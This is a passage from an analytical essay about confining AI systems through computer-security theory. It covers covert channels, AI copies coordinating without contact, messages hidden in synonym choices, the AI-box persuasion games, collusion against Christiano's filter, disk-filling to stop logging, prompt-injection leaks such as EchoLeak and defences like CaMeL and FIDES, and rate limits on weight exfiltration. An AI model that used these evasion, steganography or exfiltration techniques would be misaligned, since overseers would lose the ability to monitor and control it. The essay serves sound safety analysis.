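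Developers have to treat a confined AI as a possible Trojan horse, because they don't know what it will try. But a covert channel also needs a receiver, which may be missing. If the AI has a machine to itself and nobody outside is waiting for a message, no one is there to read its effects on caches, locks and system load. The cache partitions that Ge and colleagues built into seL4 protect one tenant of a machine from another, and a developer can get much of that protection by giving the AI its own machine. Proctor and Neumann describe the extreme case, a separate and unconnected computer for each level of secrecy. This arrangement has no covert channels, but people have to carry data between machines by hand.

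This relief applies only to outgoing signals. In the Spectre attack, the program inside the sandbox is the receiver, and the sender is a trusted program that was not written to send anything. Proctor and Neumann also mention channels that need no Trojan horse, such as when a user can see how busy the system is at security levels above their own. An AI that times its hypervisor's replies would be using this kind of channel.

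An AI also doesn't need an accomplice to use a channel that people built for communication. A network cable, for example, leads to computers that answer anyone who follows the public standards. Yampolskiy's example of Morse code from a cooling fan is an intermediate case, because many people know Morse code, but one of them would have to suspect that the fan was being used to send a message.

### A human accomplice

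An AI that a company has trained for itself has no outside owner, but an outsider could take that role by tampering with the training. If a foreign intelligence service did this, the AI would be the sender and the service the listener, and they would share a code, as in Lampson's case. Schroeder de Witt's agent, trained by the tax firm, is a commercial version of the same case.

If nobody is already receiving its signals, the AI would have to recruit somebody. In Guillotine, Mickens and colleagues expect that a model might manipulate the technicians who look after its hardware, so they call for chips that reveal tampering and for regular inspections. The inspectors would also check for added equipment, because a technician could install a small radio receiver that makes a working channel out of an emission nobody could use before.

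To recruit a technician, though, the AI needs another channel first, most obviously conversation. If it wins the technician over, it has already got its most important message past its keepers. An employee who is allowed to read the AI's answers can also receive instructions without a covert channel, just as Proctor and Neumann's fully cleared spy can read the files without one. A covert channel such as fan noise would add secrecy, because a laboratory is likely to log the answers and unlikely to log the noise.

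### Another copy of the same AI

In Lampson's problem, the program and its owner share a code because the owner wrote it into the program. Two copies of an AI might share a code without ever having been in contact.

Two copies of an AI could settle on a code for signalling through the system load without arranging it in advance. Each would choose the code it expects the other to choose, which game theorists call a Schelling point. Two friends who have to meet in Paris but haven't agreed where may both go to the Eiffel Tower for the same reason. The copies should be far better at this than the friends because they reason in the same way, so each is likely to guess the other's choice correctly. The file-lock handshake could then work between two programs that nobody had prepared for it.

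The copies might not need to signal each other to coordinate. Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the sequel to his post on cryptographic boxes, proposes questioning many AIs one at a time. A commenter objected that the AIs could predict one another's choices and act together without any contact. If so, closing every channel between them would not stop them from coordinating.

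*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* relies on the opposite expectation. It suggests putting the same question to several slightly different AIs that cannot communicate, so that a lie will pass only if they all tell it. If three AIs choose independently among 1,000 equally tempting lies, the chance that they all choose the same one is one in a million. Three identical copies that receive identical questions and contain no randomness will always give the same answer.

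The check therefore depends on how much the AIs differ. Developers who train several systems on much the same text should not assume that the systems will choose independently, because similar training may lead them all to the same lie. The paper recommends AIs with different motivations that are unknown to one another.

Each Guillotine machine identifies itself as one whenever it makes a network connection, and refuses connections from other Guillotine machines, so that models can't work together on improving themselves. Two models could still communicate through a person who reads one's answers and types them into the other. Proctor and Neumann expect the same weakness in their unconnected computers. The procedures for carrying data by hand may grow so complex that accidents become frequent and deliberate leaks become easy to arrange.

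### Its own later runs

A Guillotine hypervisor clears leftover state from a model's processor cores partly to delete anything the model has hidden there for later. Mickens and colleagues remark in a footnote that the model would be both the sender and the receiver. It would be very well suited to receive its own messages, since it could find and decode them and would probably still have the same aims.

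Lampson's rule against memory seems to cover this case, but he had a different reason for it. A tax program that remembers the translator's figures is dangerous because the firm may be the next to call it. If she were the only person who ever used the program, its memory could return her data only to her, so nothing would leak. A confined AI may also have only one operator, in which case its memory would not leak one user's data to another. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* still recommends resetting the AI after each run, to prevent certain long-term plans from developing.

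The rule is also harder to enforce on a learning system, which can keep information in several places, including some outside the program.

| Where information can survive | Does it break Lampson's rule? | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), if they stay fixed while it works | No. They hold a great deal, but nothing from earlier calls | Nothing further |
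| The same parameters, if developers go on training the model on its past conversations | Yes, and nobody can read off what the model has retained | Stop the training, or choose what goes into it |
| Notes that the AI keeps for itself | Yes, openly | Read, rewrite or delete them |
| Leftover state in processors and other hardware | Yes, without anyone having intended it | Clear it between runs |
| Earlier answers that the operator pastes into a new question | No. The program has kept nothing | Ask each question afresh |

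The last row is a difficult case for Lampson's rule because the program follows the rule, yet the information still comes back through the caller, whom Lampson had no reason to restrict.

Reading the notes may not reveal a message hidden in them. Suppose an AI summarises its day's work in 500 words, and at 40 places it could equally well have used either of two synonyms. Its choices can carry 40 bits, twice the number needed to encode the translator's income. The operator sees only a dull, accurate summary, but the next run of the AI can also read the message, because it would have chosen the same code. The operator could remove the synonym choices by rewriting the summary in her own words, but the AI's choice of which facts to mention could still carry information.

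A strict ban on memory avoids all this, and Lampson's customer loses nothing by it because the tax program can do each year's return from scratch. But an AI that works for weeks on one research problem loses most of its value if it has to start over every morning, so its operators will want to let it carry some information over.

### People who do not know they are receiving

A person who doesn't know that a signal exists can't decode it but can still pass it on. If an engineer posts a puzzling log on a public forum to ask for advice, the engineer becomes part of the channel, and every reader who knows the code receives any message hidden in the log.

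An unwitting person can also act on a message in plain language, as Alice does when she builds a machine she doesn't understand. Yudkowsky says in the rules for a role-playing game, described below, that where security is lax, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone. The janitor has no authority to release anything, and he doesn't need to know what he is talking to.

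If Lampson's transitivity rule were applied to people instead of programs, everyone who handles the AI's output, and everyone they pass it to, would have to be confined or trusted. Trusting them not to leak would not be enough, because an honest janitor may do what the AI wants if he doesn't realize that anyone wants it.

### The operator

Lampson put no limit on what a program may tell its caller, but many writers on AI consider that the most dangerous output. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls social engineering, or manipulating people into breaking their own security, the most dangerous tool a confined AI would have. The paper suggests picturing the AI as a committee of extremely clever and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. Such an AI could promise an end to poverty, war and disease, so an unselfish operator would be no safer than a greedy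 one. It could also exploit rivalries inside the organisation that keeps it.

A superintelligent AI and its operator have everything the classical pairing of sender and receiver needs. The operator is already listening to the AI, and ordinary language serves as the code. She can play the receiver's part without being disloyal, as long as she can be persuaded.

Yudkowsky ran his AI-box experiments to test whether a determined person could simply refuse to release a confined AI. He played the AI in a private text chat, and his opponent played the gatekeeper, who could release it. He wanted gatekeepers who recommended boxing a superhuman AI and could not imagine how one might persuade them to let it out. They had to keep talking for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky paid them a small sum if they did not release him. Nathan Russell, who played in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean, who played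 that July for $20, both let him out.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules. The player acting as the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to release the AI. Within the game, that player may invent almost anything. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can produce one and declare that it works. The gatekeeper may be illogical, drop out of character or refuse every argument, but may not stop talking or consult anyone. Accepting the plans for a dangerous machine does not count as a release. The game therefore tests whether an AI can persuade someone to release it, but not whether it could do harm without being released.

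In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games he played after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two. Then he stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose.

Nobody has published what Yudkowsky said. The rules forbid either player to reveal more than the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wants this secrecy because he thinks readers who saw a winning argument would insist it could never have worked on them. He has disclosed only that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

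That reason is fair, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking why a gatekeeper gave in, which matters most. He may have come to believe that releasing a real AI would be right, or he may equally have given in for a reason that applies only to a game between two people with $10 at stake. Even the terms are a little uncertain. Under the 2002 rules, Yudkowsky pays a gatekeeper who holds out, but a footnote in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a game in which only the gatekeeper staked money, and he lost and paid $20.

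Three wins in five games are too few to show how often the method works. If the games were independent trials under the same conditions, the result would fit any success rate from about 15 to about 95 per cent. But the conditions changed, and both defeats came after the stakes rose. A gatekeeper with thousands of dollars to lose has a reason to refuse that is unrelated to the argument. The operator of a real AI would have much more at stake whether they released it or refused, since releasing a friendly AI might save many lives.

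Other people's games add more variety than evidence. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one game as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and wrote new rules after finding the existing ones inadequate. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of losing. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI's player failed to get out, and the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting. These players chose both to take part and to write about it, so their results are not a fair sample.

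A commenter on the last of these made the best practical objection. He said that if he faced a real AI, he would tell it that its case sounded plausible, then sleep on it and ask some other clever people. The rules of the game forbid this, but a laboratory could require it. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers and left others to try them.

He calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are good evidence against the claim that a person who has firmly decided to refuse will always keep refusing, but they don't show how many operators would give in, or how soon.

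### Measuring persuasion

Better numbers exist for a milder form of influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with either a person or one of several commercial AI models, without being told which. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, participants rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

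The researchers made the human side as strong as they could. They held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Then 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

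| Human persuaders | Points gained over the control group | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, so it does not add up to the same total as the others. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average.

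The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words a message and took a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and the participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

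The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 per cent of the bonus, and the AI by 21.3 per cent.

These experiments did not test whether an AI could persuade an operator to release it. The participants had no duty to resist and no warning that the other party might be hostile, and they had little to lose by giving away part of a pound. The software also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text. An expert operator might be harder to persuade, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the topic. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in the first three experiments after five to ten months, a gain of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

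But an operator may talk to the AI every working day rather than for a single 14-minute conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody has yet measured the effect of repeated conversations. Their models were also commercial products following a simple instruction to provide information, not superintelligences with plans of their own. Still, the debaters were skilled and well prepared and could not match the AI, so it is unsafe to assume that skill and preparation will protect an operator.

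The results also support extending Lampson's less demanding remedy, limiting a channel's capacity, to conversation. Restricting the AI's messages to human length and speed removed its advantage, though it was still about as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

### Fixing the set of answers

A stricter remedy is to apply masking to the operator's channel. The operator cannot specify an answer she does not know, but she can specify a list it must come from. If the list has n entries, each answer carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(n) bits. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers an AI that may say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which limits each answer to 1.58 bits. If the AI may give a probability to three significant figures, each answer can carry about 10 bits. Sending the translator's 20-bit income would take 13 answers of the first kind or two of the second.

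The AI could also send information by choosing when to reply. To prevent this, Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* proposes a filter that accepts messages for the first ten minutes and always reports at exactly the ten-minute mark, which amounts to applying Lampson's enforcement rule to a conversation.

An AI that can only choose among three fixed answers cannot make a long series of claims, promise to end disease or learn an operator's weaknesses by chatting with her. Fixing the answers therefore removes nearly all the danger from persuasive talk.

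However, counting bits measures how much a receiver with the code could extract, whereas the operator simply reads the answer and believes it. If she asks whether a new drug is safe and the AI falsely answers "yes", that single bit may do great harm. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* accepts that an AI restricted in this way could still steer human development through the content of its answers.

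The paper proposes checking a random sample of the AI's answers after it has given them, using only questions that people could solve with enough time. If 1,000 sampled answers are all correct, the operators can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a thousand are wrong. That is reassuring if the AI is merely careless, but a calculating AI might lie only once in a million answers, at the point where it mattered most, and a check of 1,000 would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the lie.

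Christiano tried to get a whole document out of an AI through single bits, without letting the AI choose what was in it. His method is for problems where a program can check a solution, such as finding a proof of a theorem. The AI gives its solution to the filter, and the filter tells the operators only whether it was valid. Suppose that there are three valid solutions, 011, 101 and 110, and that the operators use a new AI for each question:

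1. They ask for a solution one digit long, then two digits, then three. The first two AIs fail and the third succeeds.
2. They ask for a three-digit solution that begins with 0. The AI succeeds.
3. They ask for one that begins with 00. The AI fails, so the solution must begin with 01.
4. They ask for 010. The AI fails, which leaves 011.

The operators now have the first solution in numerical order. An AI that would rather have given them 110, perhaps because 110 contained a hidden threat, could not have done so. A more efficient version of the procedure would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long.

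The filter checks every solution, so an AI cannot fake a success, but it can pretend to fail. To counter this, Christiano proposed rewarding each AI that succeeded, punishing each one that did not, and building AIs that cared more about the reward or punishment than about anything that might happen later.

The problem comes from the other AIs. Suppose they all want the operators to end up with 110. The AI asked for a solution beginning with 0 pretends to fail and is punished. The next AI, asked for one beginning with 10, does the same. The operators conclude that the solution begins with 11, and the following AI gives them 110. The AIs coordinate without sending each other messages, because each works out what the rest would do.

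Christiano first replied that no AI would accept the worst possible fate for itself to do another a favour. He later conceded that nobody knew how to prove this, even for a perfectly rational agent, and then added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

He had also pointed out a limit that would remain even if every AI cooperated. The method prevents an AI from picking a harmful solution out of many, but it doesn't help if most of the solutions are harmful. If nearly every cancer cure that passed the filter's test also killed people in some way the test did not cover, operators who asked for the first cure on the list would probably get a deadly one.

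## Leaking a secret compared with acting on the world

A deadly cancer cure that passed Christiano's filter would not reveal anybody's secret. Lampson thought a service could injure its customer in two ways, by failing to perform as advertised or by leaking her data. He would count the deadly cure as the first kind of injury, but his rules deal only with leaks. Later work on confinement mostly kept the same focus. Forty years after Lampson, *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013) still described the aim as preventing sensitive information from getting out.

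### When a wrong answer leaves evidence

Lampson left wrong answers out of the confinement problem because the customer keeps the evidence. That reasoning works well for the translator, since she can find the firm, the firm can pay, and the payment makes up for what she lost.

It works less well for some other ordinary software. Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, points out that commercial systems can seldom correct bad data automatically, so people notice an error only when it affects somebody. If a program understates the translator's pension contributions, she may not find out until she retires, and by then the firm may have closed.

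Suppose an AI gives Alice the design for a machine no human could have invented. She keeps the design, so in a sense she has all the evidence, but nobody understands it well enough to tell whether it is sound or harmful. The first sign of a fault may be the harm itself. A court could still hold the developer responsible afterwards, which gives the developer a reason to be careful. However, the developer can't pay out more than it owns, and compensation can't help victims who have died.

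In *Retroactive Security*, Lampson later put much more weight on what people do after a failure. He argues that access control has failed to prevent breaches, and that real-world security depends mainly on punishment and repair. Burglars stay away because they fear jail, and the financial system is secure mainly because people can undo almost any transaction.

The threat of punishment might restrain an AI that wanted to keep running and expected to be caught, but developers can't count on either condition holding. Repair is more promising. Developers could make sure in advance that they can undo an AI's actions, for example by letting it edit only files whose earlier versions they keep, or by holding its payments for a day before sending them. This helps much less once the AI's output affects anything outside a computer, since nobody can recall a virus after it has infected people.

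| What goes wrong | Can the victim tell? | Who could pay? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tax program gets the sum wrong | Yes, by redoing the sum | The firm | Yes, with a corrected return and a refund |
| The firm learns the translator's income | Usually not | The firm, if she ever finds out | No |
| An AI pays a stranger from her account | Yes, from her bank statement | The bank or the developer | Often, if she acts quickly |
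| An AI falsifies its own safety test | Not from the test results | The developer | Yes, until somebody relies on the result |
| A drug that an AI designed harms patients years later | Only when they fall ill | The developer, up to what it owns | No |

The harmful drug is more like the leak than the wrong tax return. Lampson worried about leaks because the victim gets no sign of them and has no grounds for a claim. He set wrong answers aside because they give the victim both. When a superintelligent AI produces a design that nobody can check, the victim may have neither until it is too late, so by Lampson's reasoning, wrong answers from such an AI should be taken seriously.

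Lampson saw only one general technical remedy, certifying the program, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that for a large AI. Developers can still control which files, machines and decisions the AI's output can affect. Security engineers call this protecting integrity, and they have studied it for almost as long as confinement.

### Biba's mirror image

Confidentiality concerns who may read information, and integrity concerns who may change it. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, explains why a computer needs separate rules for each. A database of transport routes might contain nothing secret, and many unimportant programs might use it, but military supplies would depend on it in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read the database but only a few people should be able to change it, and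 a single secrecy label cannot express both requirements.

Biba gave every program and file an integrity level, which is higher if an improper change could do more damage. His best-known policy, strict integrity, reverses the Bell-LaPadula rules for secrecy. In the table, L(p) is the level of a program and L(f) is the level of a file. A high level means secret in the first row and trusted in the second.

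| | The program may read the file if | The program may write to the file if |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidentiality (Bell-LaPadula)** | L(f) ≤ L(p) | L(p) ≤ L(f) |
| **Integrity (Biba)** | L(p) ≤ L(f) | L(f) ≤ L(p) |

The Bell-LaPadula rules keep secrets from flowing down to people without clearance, while Biba's rules keep bad data from flowing up into files that people rely on. To see why they work, suppose a program reads file A and then writes to file B. It may read A only if L(program) ≤ L(A), and write to B only if L(B) ≤ L(program). Together these give

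L(B) ≤ L(program) ≤ L(A).

If another program then copies B into C, the same reasoning gives L(C) ≤ L(B), and likewise for a chain of any length. Nothing from an untrusted file can therefore end up in a more trusted one. The argument requires only that the supervisor enforce the rules, regardless of what the programs compute or how capable they are.

An AI in a sealed laboratory could give itself excellent marks without leaking anything. If the developers put the AI at a low integrity level and the marks at a high one, a strict integrity policy forbids the AI to write to the marks.

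An integrity policy does not make the AI's own answers correct. MITRE considers a program to have integrity if people can trust it to keep to a defined code of behaviour, and assumes that somebody has already checked that it does. The policy then protects the program from outside interference. The MITRE report compares this with guarding a person. Guards can keep out an attacker with a knife or a cook with poison, but they cannot stop the person from neglecting their own health. The report leaves faults inside a program to program verification, much as Lampson left them to certification. An AI that deliberately gives Alice a harmful design has a fault of this kind.

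### What survives the reversal

The theory of noninterference applies almost unchanged to acting on the world. *Formalization of security* (Barthe, 2026) treats the basic confidentiality and integrity policies as two instances of noninterference. In the sealed laboratory, the test record must be the same whether or not the AI gives any commands. Engineers can prove this step by step, as they do for leaks.

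Covert channels also matter when the concern is an AI acting on the world. Proctor and Neumann note that a Trojan horse at a low integrity level might use one to contaminate trusted data that it has no permission to change. Suppose an AI shares a disk quota with the program that logs its behaviour. By filling the disk just before it does something suspicious, the AI could stop the program from logging it. This is the disk-quota leak in reverse, and giving the AI and the logger separate quotas prevents both.

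Masking survives less well, because a customer who could dictate the right answer would not need the program.

Spare copies help repair damage but make secrets harder to protect. If an AI corrupts a file, a backup restores it, but a backup of a secret gives a thief another copy to steal. Similarly, developers could run the same calculation on three machines and accept the majority result. This protects the result against a fault in one machine, but any of the three could leak the data.

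The two kinds of protection can also conflict. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a payroll program that works out an employee's pay, waits for confirmation and then resets the hours worked to zero. If pay is secret and hours are not, the timing of the confirmation could leak something about the pay. A filter can close this channel by replying immediately, before anything has read the hours. The machine then has to keep old versions of the hours so that the pay calculation can still find the right one. But it cannot keep them forever, and nobody finds out if the original request gets lost, so closing the leak makes it more likely that somebody gets the wrong pay.

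In *Graded Modal Types for Integrity and Confidentiality*, Marshall (2023) found that treating integrity as confidentiality with the security levels reversed did not work well when one programming language had to enforce both, and added a separate kind of label for integrity.

### Letting something through

A strict integrity policy would make an AI useless to its operator. Because the AI's answers are untrusted and the operator's decisions matter, the policy would forbid the operator to read the answers.

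Useful systems therefore need exceptions. Declassification relaxes a confidentiality policy, and endorsement relaxes an integrity policy (*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, 2011). A laboratory declassifies a secret by deciding to publish it, and endorses an AI's answer by deciding to rely on it.

Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich (2026), in *The Duality of Information Flow*, observe that nearly all practical programs need such exceptions. Even a password checker has to leak a little, because rejecting a wrong guess reveals that the password is something else. Their programming language labels each piece of data with what it depends on, and lets a programmer state what a calculation must not depend on. In one example, a neural network is vulnerable to hostile input, so it must not receive anything labelled untrusted, and the language rejects a program that feeds it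 a stranger's text. They prove that a language can permit controlled exceptions and still keep full noninterference, and they checked the results with the Lean proof assistant.

Such a language makes every exception visible and can ensure that nothing gets around it, but it cannot help Alice decide whether to endorse a hundred-page design she doesn't understand. She can check a number's prime factors with a simple calculation before endorsing them, but deciding whether to endorse the design of a new machine is the same problem that Yudkowsky and Soares raised.

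### How slow is slow enough?

When engineers could not close a covert channel, they often limited its capacity, as Lampson had suggested. The Orange Book gives figures for how far to go:

- It calls a channel of more than 100 bits per second "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. A machine that leaked secrets as fast as it normally displayed text did not deserve to be called secure.
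- It considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, given how much it could cost to slow them further.
- It wants the system to be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

These figures come from a guideline, which acknowledges that closing every channel of 1 bit per second or more may be impractical. The requirements also varied with a system's rating. According to Proctor and Neumann, systems rated B2 had to deal only with storage channels, while those rated B3 or above also had to consider timing channels.

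Whether a given rate is slow enough depends on what the attacker wants to send. A terabyte of model weights, the numbers that an AI's training adjusts, is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250,000 years to send at 1 bit per second. At the same rate, a 100-character message with 8 bits per character would take 800 seconds.

| What gets out | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 1 bit in 10 seconds |
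|---|---|---|---|
| The translator's income (20 bits) | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |
| A 100-character message (800 bits) | 8 seconds | 13 minutes | 2 hours |
| A terabyte of model weights | 2,500 years | 250,000 years | 2.5 million years |

A limit of 1 bit per second therefore protects the weights for practical purposes but hardly protects the income. Proctor and Neumann accept that slow channels may be tolerable when information loses its value quickly, as with tactical data that will no longer be secret by the time it leaks. That exception doesn't cover the translator's income, which remains sensitive for years.

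Limiting a channel's capacity works even less well against an AI trying to act on the world. Halving the capacity halves how much of a large secret can leak in a given time. But an instruction may need only a few bits, and its length doesn't limit the damage it can cause. For example, "Use the second supplier's valve and skip the pressure test" fits easily into 800 bits.

### The small message criterion

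Even a capacity of zero does not guarantee that nothing gets through. Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, prove this with a channel that slows down every time somebody uses it. The first bit takes 1 unit of time to send, the second 2, the third 4 and the fourth 8. Sending n bits takes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>n−1</sup> = 2<sup>n</sup> − 1

units, so the average rate is n / (2<sup>n</sup> − 1). Capacity is the rate over the long run, and as n grows this rate falls towards zero. Yet every bit arrives without error, and the first four take only 15 units.

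If each unit lasts a second, the translator's 20-bit income takes 1,048,575 seconds, or about 12 days, to leak. Because the channel's capacity is zero, a security officer who looked only at capacity would report that it could carry nothing. Moskowitz and Kang give a starker example of a zero-capacity channel, which transmits 100 bits perfectly in the first unit of time and only noise afterwards.

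One proposal is to supplement limits on channel capacity with a "small message criterion", which states how long a message the system may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. A laboratory might decide, for example, that no channel may deliver 10 bits within a day with 90 per cent accuracy. It could tighten the rule for more sensitive secrets.

Reducing a channel can also harm honest users. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which every user who holds a copy must agree to a change. A dishonest user can signal by voting "no", and the system can obscure the signal by adding random "no" votes. But these random votes block legitimate changes. If each of 15 users votes "no" 10% of the time, a change takes about five attempts on average. At 30%, it takes about 210.

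The small message criterion was meant for secrets, and it does not limit what the receiver may do with a message. Developers who worry about an AI's actions would need such a limit. An AI that controls a valve can do harm with a single bit, "open", and no useful limit on message length would prevent that. Developers could instead limit the bit's effect by requiring a second approval to open the valve, or by fitting a mechanical stop so that it cannot open too far.

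### Agents that leak their users' data

Lampson's original problem fits some present-day AI systems with little adjustment. Suppose the translator now uses an AI agent that reads her email, opens her files and sends messages for her. A stranger sends her an email containing hidden instructions for the agent to look up her income and put it in the web address of an image. When she asks for a summary of her inbox, the agent follows the instructions and includes the image in its answer. Her computer then tries to load the image, which sends the address, including her income, to the stranger's server.

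Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an AI will read. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. The victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

As in Lampson's 1973 problem, the program needs a customer's private data to do its job, and an outsider wants that data. But this outsider took control of the program through something it read, rather than writing the program himself, so an integrity failure caused the leak.

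Researchers had studied this combination long before there were AI agents. In an example from *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, a program releases new data depending on a request time that the requester controls. He could give a false time to get data he should not have, so the program has to check the time before relying on it. Robust declassification generalizes this into a rule that an attacker must not be able to influence what a system releases. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti and Myers, 2017) adds a matching rule for endorsement, called transparent endorsement. For example, a bidder in a sealed-bid auction might copy a rival's encrypted bid and add one pound without being able to read it. The auctioneer should not accept that bid as the bidder's own.

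CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies these ideas to agents. Suppose the translator asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested, and both his address and the document's name are in her meeting notes:

1. One language model sees her request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the address and the document's name, then sends the document.
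2. A second model reads the notes and extracts those two items. It cannot use any tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes cannot make it send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each item with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before sending the document, the software checks the labels against a security policy. If the recipient should not see the document, it stops or asks the translator.

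On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents against prompt injection, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens, the units of text that language models process, so it costs considerably more to run. These drawbacks are much smaller than those Lipner expected from closing covert channels, partly because CaMeL does not close all of them. A program that fetched a stranger's web page once for every thousand pounds of the translator's income would still reveal that income through the number of visits.

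*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, which labels data for both confidentiality and integrity and tracks the labels as the agent works. This resembles another of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, under which a program's integrity level drops whenever it reads something less trusted. An agent that has read a stranger's email could then no longer make a payment. MITRE had already pointed out that a program under this policy can lock itself out of its own work by reading the wrong file, and can recover only by starting again. FIDES reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text in a store that the planning model reads only when it has to.

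How much FIDES restricts an agent therefore depends on the task. An agent can forward a stranger's email without letting the contents affect its plan, but carrying out a request in the email lets the stranger decide what the agent does. Under a strict policy, the agent has to refuse such a request or ask the user.

Asking the user is a weak safeguard if she approves everything. Lampson (2015), in *Perspectives on security*, says nobody knows how to get users to make judgements about security. He also notes that access control has beaten information-flow control in practice. Crowell and colleagues describe one reason, drawn from HiStar, an experimental operating system that tracked information flow throughout. Developers had to restructure their software to suit it, and users had to set permissions for each new program and file. CaMeL and FIDES still need someone to write the policies, but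 they may do better if companies write them once for many users.

Debenedetti and colleagues also exclude attacks that only change what the user reads. If a stranger's email gets the agent to give the translator a false summary, no data go anywhere they shouldn't, so CaMeL does not intervene. Like Lampson, they built a defence against leaks and left the user to notice wrong answers.

### Stolen model weights

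The theft of model weights also fits Lampson's problem. The weights are confidential, but the computers that run the model must hold them in memory, as the tax program must hold the translator's income. Whoever controls those computers, whether a hacker, an employee or the AI itself, may try to send the weights to somebody outside, and the theft may leave no sign.

The size of a model's weights helps the defender, because a slow channel takes longer to leak a large secret. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes stricter security that Anthropic introduced for its models, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This is Lampson's easier remedy of limiting a channel's capacity.

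If all the outgoing connections together carry at most 1 million bits per second, a terabyte of weights takes about 93 days to leave, which gives the defenders time to notice. The limit has to apply to the total, because if 100 computers each have a separate limit of that size, a thief who controls all of them needs only 22 hours. The thief can also compress the weights. Rounding each one from 16 bits to 4 cuts the 93 days to 23, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse.

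The model's ordinary answers also have to leave the building, and they are a legitimate channel like the tax firm's bill. Suppose a service sends out a billion words a day and a thief who controls the computers hides one bit in each word. Stealing the full terabyte would take 22 years. A developer can make the theft even harder with a form of masking, in which a separate trusted computer reruns a sample of the requests with the same random choices and checks that the answers match, apart from small rounding differences. This computer does the job of the trusted intermediary who computes the bill in Lampson's scheme.

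This check works against a thief who alters the model's answers. But if the model itself hides a message in its wording, the trusted computer will produce the same words and the check will pass.

Limits on outgoing data also protect only very large secrets. At 1 million bits per second, a page describing a new training method, which might contain 16,000 bits, would leave in about a sixtieth of a second, and an 800-bit instruction to somebody outside would leave in less than a thousandth. An AI that got its weights out could run elsewhere without the developer's controls, so preventing that leak would also prevent later actions. But an AI that can already get what it wants by sending instructions doesn't need to steal its weights.

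## Which kind of boundary fails in practice

Writers on AI confinement often expect that AI agents will try to act outside their confinement and that covert channels will be its weak point. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had attacked, or tried to attack, strangers' computers. Their reports give some evidence on both expectations.

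All three organisations were measuring how well the agents could break into computers. Developers usually add filters that block dangerous requests, but testers switch them off to find out what a model can do. The test environment then has to prevent nearly all the harm by itself, so these tests rely more on confinement than ordinary use does.

### From a message board to a break-in

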